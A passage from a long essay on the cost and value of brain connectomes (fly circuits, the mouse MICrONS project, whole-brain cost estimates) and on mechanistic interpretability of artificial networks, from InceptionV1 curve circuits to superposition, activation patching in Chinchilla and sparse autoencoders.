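- **Restricted tuning.** She again tunes each wiring separately, but considers only settings that agree with independent measurements of the animal.

Liu describes shared settings as current practice. This practice favours the real wiring even when wiring makes no difference. Suppose that the real and shuffled models each work at a random half of all possible settings, scoring 1 when they work and 0 when they don't. If the researcher keeps only the settings at which the real model works and uses them for both models, the real model averages 1 while the shuffled model still averages 0.5.

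For scores that follow a bell curve, Liu derives the size of this false advantage:

bias = σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

Here σ is how much the scores vary between settings, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ measures how selective the researcher is. λ is about 0.8 if she keeps the best half of the settings and about 1.75 if she keeps the best tenth. With σ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the shuffled wiring seems worse by 0.04 in the first case and by 0.09 in the second. Tuning each wiring separately avoids this bias, since neither has to use settings chosen for the other.

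Flyvis provided an unusually clean demonstration. Liu reversed the spatial offset of every connection, which amounts to turning the network upside down. A network like this should be almost as good as the original, because somebody could turn its readout upside down too. Liu calculated that it can come within 0.07 of the original's error, which was about 5.25. (The error is the average distance between the predicted and true motion, and answering "no motion" every time gives 5.77.)

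With the settings and readout trained for the real wiring, however, the upside-down network had an error of 7.01. A network with scrambled offsets, which destroy the shape of each cell's visual filter, had an error of 5.74. The good wiring therefore ranked below the damaged one, in all 50 versions of flyvis. Another 20,000 steps of training narrowed the gap but did not correct the ranking in any of the five versions that Liu retrained. Anyone who starts with a network trained on the real connectome and briefly retrains a shuffled version should expect the same problem.

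### The head-direction ring

Some claims about wiring still passed testing. Flies track which way they are facing with neurons connected in a ring. A bump of activity on the ring works like a compass needle, moving round as the fly turns and staying in place in the dark. Liu modelled 155 neurons of this circuit with 400 combinations of values for six unmeasured properties, including the strengths of excitation and inhibition.

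The real wiring held a bump in the dark at 42% of the settings. That fell to 10% when Liu shuffled the connections with the cells that push the bump round, and to 5% when Liu shuffled the outputs of the inhibitory cells. Two rewirings that were more thorough, keeping only the number of connections per neuron, never held a bump. The real wiring also did best when Liu tuned each wiring separately, with a top memory score of 0.88, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for the two partial shuffles and less than 0.29 for the thorough ones.

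The bump also has to move in the right direction. At settings where the real circuit could store a heading, it tracked turns in 71% of runs, and in 86% of those the bump moved in the direction the anatomy predicts. The partly shuffled circuits tracked turns less often, and when they did, the bump moved in the predicted direction only about half the time.

The ring passes only two of the three comparisons, because Liu had no independent measurements to restrict its settings. The result for shared settings is also somewhat biased. To measure the bias, Liu took pairs of shuffled circuits and labelled one of each pair "real". For the inhibitory cells, the false label accounted for 0.18 of the true wiring's apparent advantage of 0.42. Liu also cites Yad and Nabila, who found that a shuffled compass circuit can hold a heading if each neuron has its own trained gain, although the circuit then no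 longer uses a ring. So the wiring seems to explain why the fly uses a ring, though other wiring can also hold a heading.

### The mushroom body

The mushroom body is where flies learn which smells predict reward or punishment. An odour activates a small share of about 5,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, which connect to 96 output neurons that favour approach or avoidance. When a reward or punishment follows, neurons that release dopamine weaken the connections between the active Kenyon cells and particular output neurons. Liu built a model of this circuit from FlyWire and taught it 60 odours in sequence, repeating the test with 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured properties. The score was the share of odours the model still remembered correctly at the end, where chance would give 0.5.

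In the real wiring, the dopamine neurons for reward and for punishment mostly reach different outputs. When Liu mixed up these connections, memory got worse by 0.22 with shared settings, 0.40 with separate tuning and 0.22 with restricted tuning. No setting favoured the mixed version. This is the only important claim that passed all three tests, but it is not very surprising, since a model that receives the same teaching signal for good and bad events will have difficulty distinguishing them.

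The results differed for the wiring from Kenyon cells to outputs. Liu shuffled the identities of the Kenyon cells, so that their three subtypes no longer had distinct outputs. The real wiring outperformed the shuffled wiring by 0.09 both with shared settings and with separate tuning, but did worse by 0.09 with restricted tuning.

The results depended almost entirely on one number, the proportion of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. These cells make up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells, but biologists report that they are the easiest to excite, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active ones. Restricted tuning therefore allowed only settings above that figure, but the model with the real wiring learned best when the proportion was well below it. Choosing settings by how well the model learned had therefore produced settings that a real fly probably does not have, and tuning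 each wiring separately did not help.

Liu was able to be more exact using a 2026 imaging study, in which an odour activated on average about 30% of α′β′ cells and 10% and 7% of the other two subtypes. Given FlyWire's cell counts for each subtype, α′β′ cells would make up about 44% of the active cells. Liu reran the model at shares from 34% to 50%. With the real wiring, the model reached the learning criterion at only 1 of 120 settings, and its memory score was 0.51, almost exactly chance. The shuffled versions reached the criterion at about 30% of the settings.

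Real flies learn smells, so their wiring can't be bad for learning. Either the model is missing something or the imaging does not apply to this task. Liu suggests that the model may lack a form of inhibition specific to the α′β′ cells, or may read their outputs wrongly. A modest measurement error would not explain the result, because the imaging would have to be wrong about the α′β′ cells by almost a factor of three to bring the proportion down to 22%, where real and shuffled wiring are roughly equal.

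The reversal is less certain than the failure to learn at realistic proportions. Liu wrote down four predictions before a new run, and all four were correct, but only 11 settings in that run both allowed learning and lay in the permitted range. The failure is also the more useful result, because a modeller who stopped at the 0.09 advantage would have had no reason to look for the missing mechanism. Liu also tried a simpler model in which all Kenyon cells are equally easy to excite. In that model, the real wiring did better in every comparison that could be made, because the α′β′ cells were hardly ever active.

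### Which circuits the wiring explained

The wiring has been most informative about the compass, motion vision, and the pathways for feeding and antennal grooming. The ocelli may join this list if an experiment confirms the proposed circuit. In each case, biologists already had a good idea of what the circuit does, and the map helped explain how its neurons do it. For example, biologists had recorded the compass bump in living flies by 2015, years before they had a connectome of the circuit. The worm's touch reflex also fits this pattern.

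These circuits also depend mainly on how their neurons are connected, and less on the exact strengths of the connections. A ring of neurons that excite their neighbours and inhibit the far side will hold a bump of activity over a wide range of strengths. A neuron excited by one eye and inhibited by the other will compare the two eyes' signals for almost any reasonable strengths. A connectome records the arrangement of connections well, and now includes a fair guess at whether each one excites or inhibits.

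The mushroom body is harder because the arrangement of connections leaves out much of what matters there. The inputs to Kenyon cells are close to random, and shuffling them in Liu's model made no clear difference to memory at 99% of the settings. A fly stores what it has learned about a smell in how strongly each Kenyon cell affects the outputs. In Liu's model, learning changes those strengths but not which cells are connected.

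## The mouse: a cubic millimetre, and the price of a whole brain

Nobody recorded the brain activity of the flies used for the adult maps, so modellers have to check one fly's wiring against recordings from others. It would be better to have both from the same animal. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of "asking for the impossible". In 2025 a consortium of American laboratories published something close to that for a mouse.

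### Recording first, mapping second

The project was called MICrONS, for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, it began at IARPA, a US intelligence research agency that hoped reverse-engineering the brain would improve machine learning. The New York Times (2025) reports a budget of $100 million, starting in 2016. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* reports that the work involved more than 150 scientists and took over seven years.

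*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine used a mouse whose excitatory neurons glow when active. They held its head still, let it walk on a treadmill and showed it film clips, sports footage and moving patterns. In 14 sessions over about a week, each with 84 minutes of video, they recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in four visual areas.

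They then sent the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 sections. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several sections in a row. Five electron microscopes photographed the sections over six months, producing 2 petabytes of images. At Princeton, software aligned the images and traced more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses. In small samples checked by hand, the software had detected 89% of the synapses, and 96% of its detections were correct.

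The researchers still had to match the glowing cells in the recordings to cells in the map. They used blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks, and experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand.

### How much of the map is finished

The software traced dendrites well, and about 99% of the inputs it assigned to a neuron were correct. Most axons are thinner and run further, so the software often broke them into pieces. By September 2024 proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons, or 1.7% of the 84,035 that the software and proofreaders had separated from one another. Some of the corrected axons are still incomplete. An axon needs between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so a large axon can take two weeks.

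This is the reverse of the fly maps, in which proofreaders attached most of the sending sides of synapses but fewer than half of the receiving sides. It also means that correcting one axon can identify many connections. One neuron described by Bae and colleagues had 1,412 outgoing synapses. About three quarters of them led to an identifiable cell, and 365 led to cells with recordings.

The $100 million comes to about $70,000 for each of the 1,433 neurons, four times the price of a worm neuron, or about $1,200 for each of the full 84,035. Neither is a fair price for a neuron, because the money also paid for the recordings and for new tools, some later used to map the fly. But the $70,000 figure does show how far the project was from a finished map. The map is also incomplete because the cube cuts off every axon that enters or leaves it.

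### What the wiring showed

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) asked whether neurons that respond to the same things tend to connect to each other. They used 148 recorded neurons with corrected axons and 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from them. For each pair, they measured how closely the two cells' responses to videos rose and fell together.

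Neighbouring neurons may connect just because they are close, so the team used two comparison groups. One contained cells whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon but did not connect to it. The other contained cells that were in the same region but that the axon never came near. A neuron's responses were most similar to those of the cells it connected to, less similar to those of the first group and least similar to those of the second. This was true within the primary visual cortex, within the neighbouring visual areas, and for connections in either direction between them.

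The team then separated what a neuron responds to from where in the scene it responds. Axons tended to run near cells that matched their own neuron in both respects. Among the cells within reach, an axon was more likely to connect to those that responded to the same features, but responding to the same part of the scene generally didn't make a connection more likely.

The rule is weak. The correlation between how similarly two connected cells respond and how large their synapse is was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size (the square of the correlation). With 6,608 pairs of cells, the team could be confident that the relationship is not zero, but it barely helps predict the size of any particular synapse. Errors in the map may have hidden part of the general preference for similar partners, because a pair whose synapse the software missed would count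 as unconnected.

The map also does not show whether connected neurons respond alike because one drives the other, or whether they connected because they were already active together. Ding and colleagues looked for a possible function of the rule by training an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. The network developed a similar preference for connections between similar units, and removing those connections did more damage than removing random ones of the same strength. This suggests the rule could be useful to a brain, but nobody has removed the corresponding connections in a mouse.

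Other MICrONS studies found inhibitory neurons that connect only to certain types of cell. Mariela Petkova, a Harvard biophysicist outside the project, told The New York Times that finding such rules is a win because the brain turns out to be less messy than people thought. Recordings alone would not have revealed these wiring rules, but the rules do not yet explain how a mouse recognises anything.

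### What activity alone predicted

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity without using the wiring. Its inputs were the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and walking. The main part of the network learned from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. To model another mouse, the team kept that part fixed and fitted only the parts specific to the new animal, including 512 numbers per neuron describing the visual features that drive it.

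The researchers scored the model by correlating its predictions with the recordings, on a scale where 1 is the best any model could do given the noise in the neurons' responses. For the MICrONS mouse, the model's score on a typical neuron was between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the session. Models trained on only one session scored 0.48 to 0.65. In other mice, a model trained only on natural videos also predicted responses to moving dots, noise and other artificial patterns. For neurons strongly tuned to the orientation of edges, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured angle.

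The 512 numbers also carried some information about anatomy. A simple classifier used them to identify a neuron's visual area with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to choose among 11 cell types, its accuracy was 32%, compared with 9% for guessing. These results are impressive for a model trained without electron micrographs, though the cell-type accuracy was still low.

The recordings took a week, while photographing the wiring took six months, and the map of it is still unfinished years later. The population-level approach was clearly the more efficient way to predict how the visual cortex responds to a new video, which supports the fourth premise of the cost argument.

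But Wang and colleagues' model cannot predict what would happen if someone silenced a neuron. Its simulated neurons all read from the same features and send no signals to each other, so deleting one does not affect the others. A model built on the wiring could attempt that prediction, but neither team built one. The activity model also covers only a mouse passively watching a screen, and Ding and colleagues say they treat it as a black box.

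The two approaches also overlapped. Ding's team used Wang's model to measure how similar neurons were, because they could show the simulated cells 250 clips that the mouse had never watched. This measure predicted connections better than similarity calculated directly from the limited recordings.

### The price of a whole mouse brain

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres and contains 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate of what it would take to map all of it. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives the main figures:

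- $200 to $300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years
- $7 to $21 billion for proofreading
- up to 17 years in total

Together, these costs come to roughly $100 to $300 for each of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. At the $120,000 per person-year assumed earlier for the worm, that would cost $12 billion, well within the range.

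The prices per neuron for different animals cover different work.

| Map | Cost per neuron | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 | The whole process, from slicing to corrected neurons |
| Larval zebrafish, recent | About $100 | Reconstruction, with proofreading still under way |
| Whole mouse, 2023 estimate | $100 to $300 | Imaging and proofreading with the technology of 2023 |
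| Rodent neurons, 2026 | About $1,000 | Proofreading alone |
| Whole mouse, 2026 projection | About $1.40 | The whole process, if software does nearly all the proofreading |

The zebrafish figure comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the last two rows are based on Schons. The zebrafish project has also recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in the animal it is mapping. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, or at least $140 per recorded neuron.

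The figure of $1,000 per rodent neuron is hard to reconcile with Wellcome's estimate, since 70 million neurons would then cost $70 billion. Similarly, 100,000 person-years allows just under three hours per neuron, but Schons writes that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. The gaps may exist partly because people have mostly proofread larger cells from the cortex, while more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small cells with few branches.

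The drop in price since the worm looks even larger per synapse. The larger, better-studied part of the MICrONS map has about 4,000 synapses for each neuron. If the whole brain had the same ratio, Wellcome's estimate would be 3 to 8 cents per synapse, compared with about $650 for the worm.

### Cheaper proofreading

Since 2023 most of the effort to cut costs has focused on proofreading. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognise realistic neuron shapes. When the segmentation software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the resulting shape is and rejects unlikely joins. Schons credits it with reducing human proofreading about 80-fold and puts its speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours. If each hour needs one person, that is about 3,700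 person-years, or $450 million, which would save more than 95% of the labour in Wellcome's estimate. This calculation assumes that the rest of the brain is no harder than the tissue already tested.

Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart before imaging them. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes PRISM, a method in which each neuron makes a random combination of protein tags, which coloured stains then reveal. Three possible tags give eight combinations, and the 18 in Payne's demonstration give 262,144. If an axon seems to break off and a fragment beyond the gap carries the same combination, the two probably belong together. In a whole mouse brain, about 270 neurons would share each combination, so software would still need to consider position and shape. Payne hopes to reach millions or billions of combinations.

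PRISM also swells the tissue with a polymer so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its fine structure, which Payne says gives similar resolution to electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. Payne, who works for E11 Bio, the non-profit that develops PRISM, predicts that the total cost will fall at least 100-fold and that a complete mouse connectome could be ready by the end of 2029. Meeting that date would require both the image volume and the number of combinations to grow about tenfold every year.

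Schons gives a similar figure, $100 million in about five years, but later in the same essay puts the first mouse at "low hundreds of millions" and each one after it at tens of millions. Schons relies partly on E11's barcodes, so the estimate is not independent support for Payne's forecast.

The main public programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, is more cautious. The US National Institutes of Health started it in 2023, and it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS* describes one centre's plan to image 10 cubic millimetres in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Google Research contributes computing and analysis without NIH money. It compares this stage to the early Human Genome Project, when scientists spent years on a small part of the genome while they improved their tools.

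Funding may limit the programme more than technology does. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Congress had cut the budget of the NIH programme behind CONNECTS by 40% the year before, and that President Trump had just signed a further cut of 20%. Davi Bock, whose laboratory photographed the brain used for FlyWire, told the newspaper that mapping a whole mouse brain is "totally doable". Bock is now leading a $19 million effort to make connectome technology more widely available, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

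### Why old projections age badly

Wellcome's estimate multiplies the cost of the slowest step, proofreading, by the size of a mouse brain. Proofreading is also the step that engineers have most reason to improve. It made up nearly all of the cost, so automating it would cut the total by a factor of ten or more, even if every other step stayed the same. Wellcome said the job might take 100,000 person-years "today" and called for investment to reduce that figure. The $21 billion price for a mouse connectome therefore reflects the methods of 2023 and should not be used as a forecast.

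The newer projections could be too low, because other costs limit the savings from cheaper proofreading. If proofreading falls to $450 million, Wellcome's estimate of $200 to $300 million for imaging becomes a large share of the total. That estimate alone exceeds the $100 million Schons projects for the whole project, so the Schons projection also requires much cheaper imaging. Payne adds that storing the raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so software would have to compress them as they arrive. Nobody has yet demonstrated all of these savings together on a large piece of brain.

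### Simulating a brain before the data existed

In 2005 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, launched the Blue Brain Project to simulate brain tissue in biological detail without waiting for a connectome. The project had Swiss government funding and an IBM supercomputer. In 2009 Markram told an audience that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years.

The project's best-known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Markram's team had good data on the shapes and electrical behaviour of sample cells, but experimenters had measured only a few of the possible connections between cell types. The team therefore packed simulated cells into the volume, found where their branches came close, and kept some of those contacts as synapses, following rules based on the available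 measurements. The simulation reproduced several findings from real tissue, including a switch between synchronised and unsynchronised activity.

The MICrONS data show that in a real mouse, whether two neurons connect depends partly on what they respond to, not only on how close their branches come. This procedure left out that dependence. The effect is weak, so it is unclear how much the omission matters.

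The Human Brain Project, which Markram also led at first, was much bigger. The European Commission selected it in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years, the source of the often-quoted $1.6 billion. Its most famous aim was to simulate a whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. After mediation, the leadership changed and the project turned towards atlases, databases and computing tools. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a whole human brain.

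Its defenders judge it by those later aims and point to a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, two brain-inspired computers, and personalised models of patients with epilepsy, which doctors have been testing as a guide to surgery. Defenders of Blue Brain add that building a detailed model shows which measurements are missing. These are real achievements, but it is hard to say whether ordinary grants would have produced them for less.

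Both projects show that a large computer helps little when most of the values it needs are guesses. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons notes that they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell. A Stanford project plans to collect data for five years and use them to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) mentions doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

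### The case for continuing

Jain and Lichtman accept much of what critics say about the worm. They write that a grand synthesis of its genes, development, wiring and behaviour has been elusive, which they blame on the complexity of nervous systems. Evolution has filled these systems with accidental tweaks and clumsy fixes, so someone studying a wiring map by hand should not expect to find a simple explanation.

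Jain and Lichtman conclude that the field needs AI and a different standard of understanding. Under that standard, a model would have to simulate a circuit accurately, predict what happens when someone silences neurons or cuts connections, and generate artificial connectomes that nobody can distinguish from real ones. Jain leads Google's connectomics team and Lichtman works on connectomics at Harvard, so both have a stake in a standard the field can meet.

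A model could pass all three tests without anyone understanding it, which was Gao and Ganguli's objection to simulation. Accurate simulation is also not a strong argument for mapping, since Wang's model already predicts activity well without wiring data. The test with silenced neurons better supports Jain and Lichtman's case, because a map shows which cells a silenced neuron would have reached.

They have a stronger argument about disease, one that does not depend on explaining how a circuit computes. Many researchers suspect that conditions such as autism and schizophrenia involve altered wiring. Software could compare maps of affected and unaffected mice and find differences too subtle or scattered for a person to notice. This would take many maps, so the price of each additional map matters more than the price of the first. Jain and Lichtman warn that blaming a complex psychiatric condition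 on one wiring fault would be a gross oversimplification.

They also suggest that an AI model could learn to estimate synapse strengths and cell properties, which a connectome leaves out, from tissue that has both a dense map and some recordings. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's work on teacher and student networks gives some reason to think that a modest number of recordings might be enough. MICrONS already has the recordings, but most of its axons still need proofreading.

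## Artificial networks: tracing circuits and reading populations, 2020 to 2024

In March 2020, the year the fly hemibrain appeared, Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar effort for an artificial network. In *Zoom In* (2020), they asked what picture would emerge if people spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They already had the wiring, because a network's weights are stored in a file, so the hours would go into working out what the neurons and weights meant.

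"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with about 10,000 distinct neurons, which seemed few enough for a group of people to get through. The paper made three claims, which it called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, the weights between features form circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. It had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim. If that claim is false, researchers have to start again with every new model, which would be expensive.

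### Reading a curve detector from its weights

One layer of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines, each most strongly to a different orientation. They get much of their input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. A five-by-five grid of weights links each earlier detector to each later one, with one weight for each position in a small patch of the image. If a weight is positive, the earlier detector excites the later one when the earlier one fires at that position.

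When Olah and colleagues plotted the grid for two detectors of the same orientation, the positive weights formed a curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation had negative weights in the same places. The late neuron therefore responds when short pieces of curve, all bending the right way, line up along a longer one. For example, if three positions along the curve have weights of 2 for matching pieces and −2 for opposite ones, three matching pieces add up to 6, and replacing one with an opposite piece lowers the total to 2.

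Later layers combine larger parts in the same way. A car detector has positive weights for wheels at the bottom of its patch and for windows at the top.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes the most convincing test of the explanation. The researchers set the weights of a new network, around 50,000 in all, by hand, using only their account of how the curve detectors work. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, but handled colours and textures less well. In their study of the 6502 chip, Jonas and Kording mentioned replacing a part with a synthetic substitute as one criterion for understanding, but nobody has done this for a circuit in the worm.

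### Months for ten neurons

The team first expected to spend a week on the curve detectors, but the work took months, according to *Curve Detectors*, the article on what these neurons respond to. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded, and looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages.

Even then, the images he had labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for only about 55% of the neuron's total activity. The team attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and a closer look revealed faint curves in many images he had marked as having none. Barely visible changes to a drawing could also shift the neurons' activity by several standard deviations. The ten preferred orientations left two large gaps in the full circle of orientations.

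Nobody published how many hours the work took. If it took one person six months, each neuron took between two and three weeks, and at that rate all of InceptionV1 would take 500 person-years. Each neuron in the worm took about seven weeks.

The team would reject this projection. They wrote that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, from pictures of what excites them, and had spent the remaining months on checks and details. Many neurons are also rotated copies of one another, so an explanation of one covers much of its family. The team sorted all 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families, although they spent only a few minutes on some neurons. The work required for a "complete" account could therefore vary by a factor of hundreds, depending on whether it needs a label for each neuron or the kind of evidence the team gathered for the curve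 detectors.

### Neurons with several meanings

The programme's main obstacle was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different things, and more hours of work would not have removed it. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The team checked whether these images share some subtle property, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which a researcher can't consider one at a time.

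Connectomics proofreaders can correct a merge error by separating the two cells that the software joined, but a polysemantic neuron can't be split this way because it is a single unit.

Olah and colleagues found a possible explanation in the car detector. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of having another neuron just for cars. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. It works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, because later layers can then distinguish car activity from dog activity.

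In September 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each network has to squeeze a list of features, x, into a smaller number of units, h, and then recover the list as y:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make y as close to x as possible.

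If a network represents two features with a single unit, using weights of 1 and −1 and no constants, the unit's activation is x₁ − x₂. When only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the activation is 1 and the network recovers (1, 0). When only the second is present, also with a value of 1, the activation is −1 and the network recovers (0, 1). When both are present with those values, they cancel, so the activation is 0 and the network recovers neither.

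Whether sharing the unit reduces errors depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are present only 0.25% of the time. If each lost feature counts as one error, the shared unit makes 0.005 errors per input on average. A unit reserved for the first feature would lose the second every time it appeared, which is 0.05 errors per input. But if each feature were present 80% of the time, sharing the unit would cause more errors than reserving it.

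*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the same model and describes how interference between features grows as more of them share the same units. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports a range in which the network overlaps some features and drops others entirely.

Elhage's team thought their model matched real networks in one important way, which is that both contain some polysemantic neurons and some with a single clear meaning. They were much less sure that the finer details would carry over. Researchers were still arguing about the hypothesis in 2026. If it is right, the 2020 programme studied the wrong units, because features are directions in activation space and anyone who studies neurons one by one will keep finding mixtures of features.

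### One task in a model with 70 billion parameters

Some researchers avoided the problem by working with larger parts. A language model consists mostly of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLPs, layers of ordinary units that process each position separately. In February 2023 Neel Nanda said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the core of the field was whether people could understand a single trained model, "even if this takes a lot of time and a lot of effort".

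Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied circuit analysis to part of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to a multiple-choice question to the letter beside it, leaving aside how it finds the right answer. They could not have studied this ability in a much smaller Chinchilla, because a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about as good as guessing, while the largest scored 68%.

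Their main tool was activation patching. Suppose the right answer to one question is B and the right answer to another is D. The researcher runs the model on the first question and saves the output of one attention head. Then she runs it on the second question, but replaces that head's output with the saved one. If this makes the model more likely to answer B, the head carries information about which letter is correct.

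Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, which makes 5,200 components. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 of them, fewer than 1%, supplied 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter on multiple-choice questions. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. Among them were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output.

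The team then studied what information these heads use. Three of the 128 dimensions available to each head were enough to describe how the heads choose between labels. The team guessed that these dimensions encode something like "the second item in the list", and tested this by changing the labels from A, B, C and D to random letters such as O, E, B and P. The three-dimensional description then recovered only a third to a half of the loss, a measure of prediction error. The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and something specific to the usual letters.

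The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the team patched them individually and let the change spread through the model. Later components may have compensated, but the team had no satisfying explanation. They wrote a short program to describe the correct letter heads and concluded that any description simple enough to read would leave out details that probably matter on unusual inputs.

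The paper calls the manual work "very labor intensive". Nanda, a co-author but not a main contributor, described it as "a many month manual slog" when he posted the paper online. The work produced a partial account of the last steps of one narrow task, and most of the circuit feeding into those steps was still unknown. But the standard methods had worked on a model hundreds of times larger than those in earlier studies. Nanda concluded that results are probably messy at every scale, so small models are a good place to work.

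### Dictionaries of features

The Chinchilla team treated each MLP as a single part, which hid what its individual units were doing. In 2023 several groups tried to separate the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders. Each is a second network trained to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

If x is a list of activations, the autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature in the dictionary is present, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

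f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f is the list of strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. Wₑ and W_d are tables of learned weights, and bₑ and b_d are lists of learned constants. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in the space of activations. Training tries to make the following as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Every direction has a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

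For example, suppose two units both have an activation of 3. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a strength of 3, can rebuild (3, 3) with a total strength of 6. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), that direction alone can rebuild it with a strength of 4.24. The penalty is lower for the diagonal, which is why the method uses few features at a time.

The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly too weak. With λ at 0.5, the loss is lowest at a strength of 3.99 instead of 4.24. The formula doesn't measure whether people can understand the features. Researchers hoped that a dictionary with few active features would also be understandable, and they had to check this afterwards.

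In October 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a dictionary of features for a language model with one layer and 512 MLP units. It included features for DNA sequences, Arabic script and legal language. Most of the features were not apparent from any single neuron. Anthropic said the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science. Within eight months, Anthropic and OpenAI had built dictionaries for commercial models.

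| Model | Features in the dictionary | How good the reconstruction was |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, October 2023 | 512 to 131,072 | With about 4,000 features, it kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | About 1, 4 and 34 million | It explained at least 65% of the variance in one layer's activations |
| GPT-4, June 2024 | 16 million | With it in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute |

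The three measures are not comparable, but all show a substantial loss. The GPT-4 result is probably the easiest to interpret. The performance lost because of what the dictionary missed was equivalent to about nine tenths of the compute OpenAI had spent on training. In the online debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic found the early dictionary results encouraging but made a similar complaint. He thought the field was far from its ambitious goals because its explanations accounted for so little of models' performance.

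The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the Anthropic team found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's 34 million features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a large sample of text.

But the method did help with the problem that had stopped the circuits programme. In 2024 a researcher used sparse autoencoders to split some polysemantic neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 into features with clearer meanings. The autoencoders also revealed more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the range of orientations covered by the ten original neurons.

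### The price of labels and dictionaries

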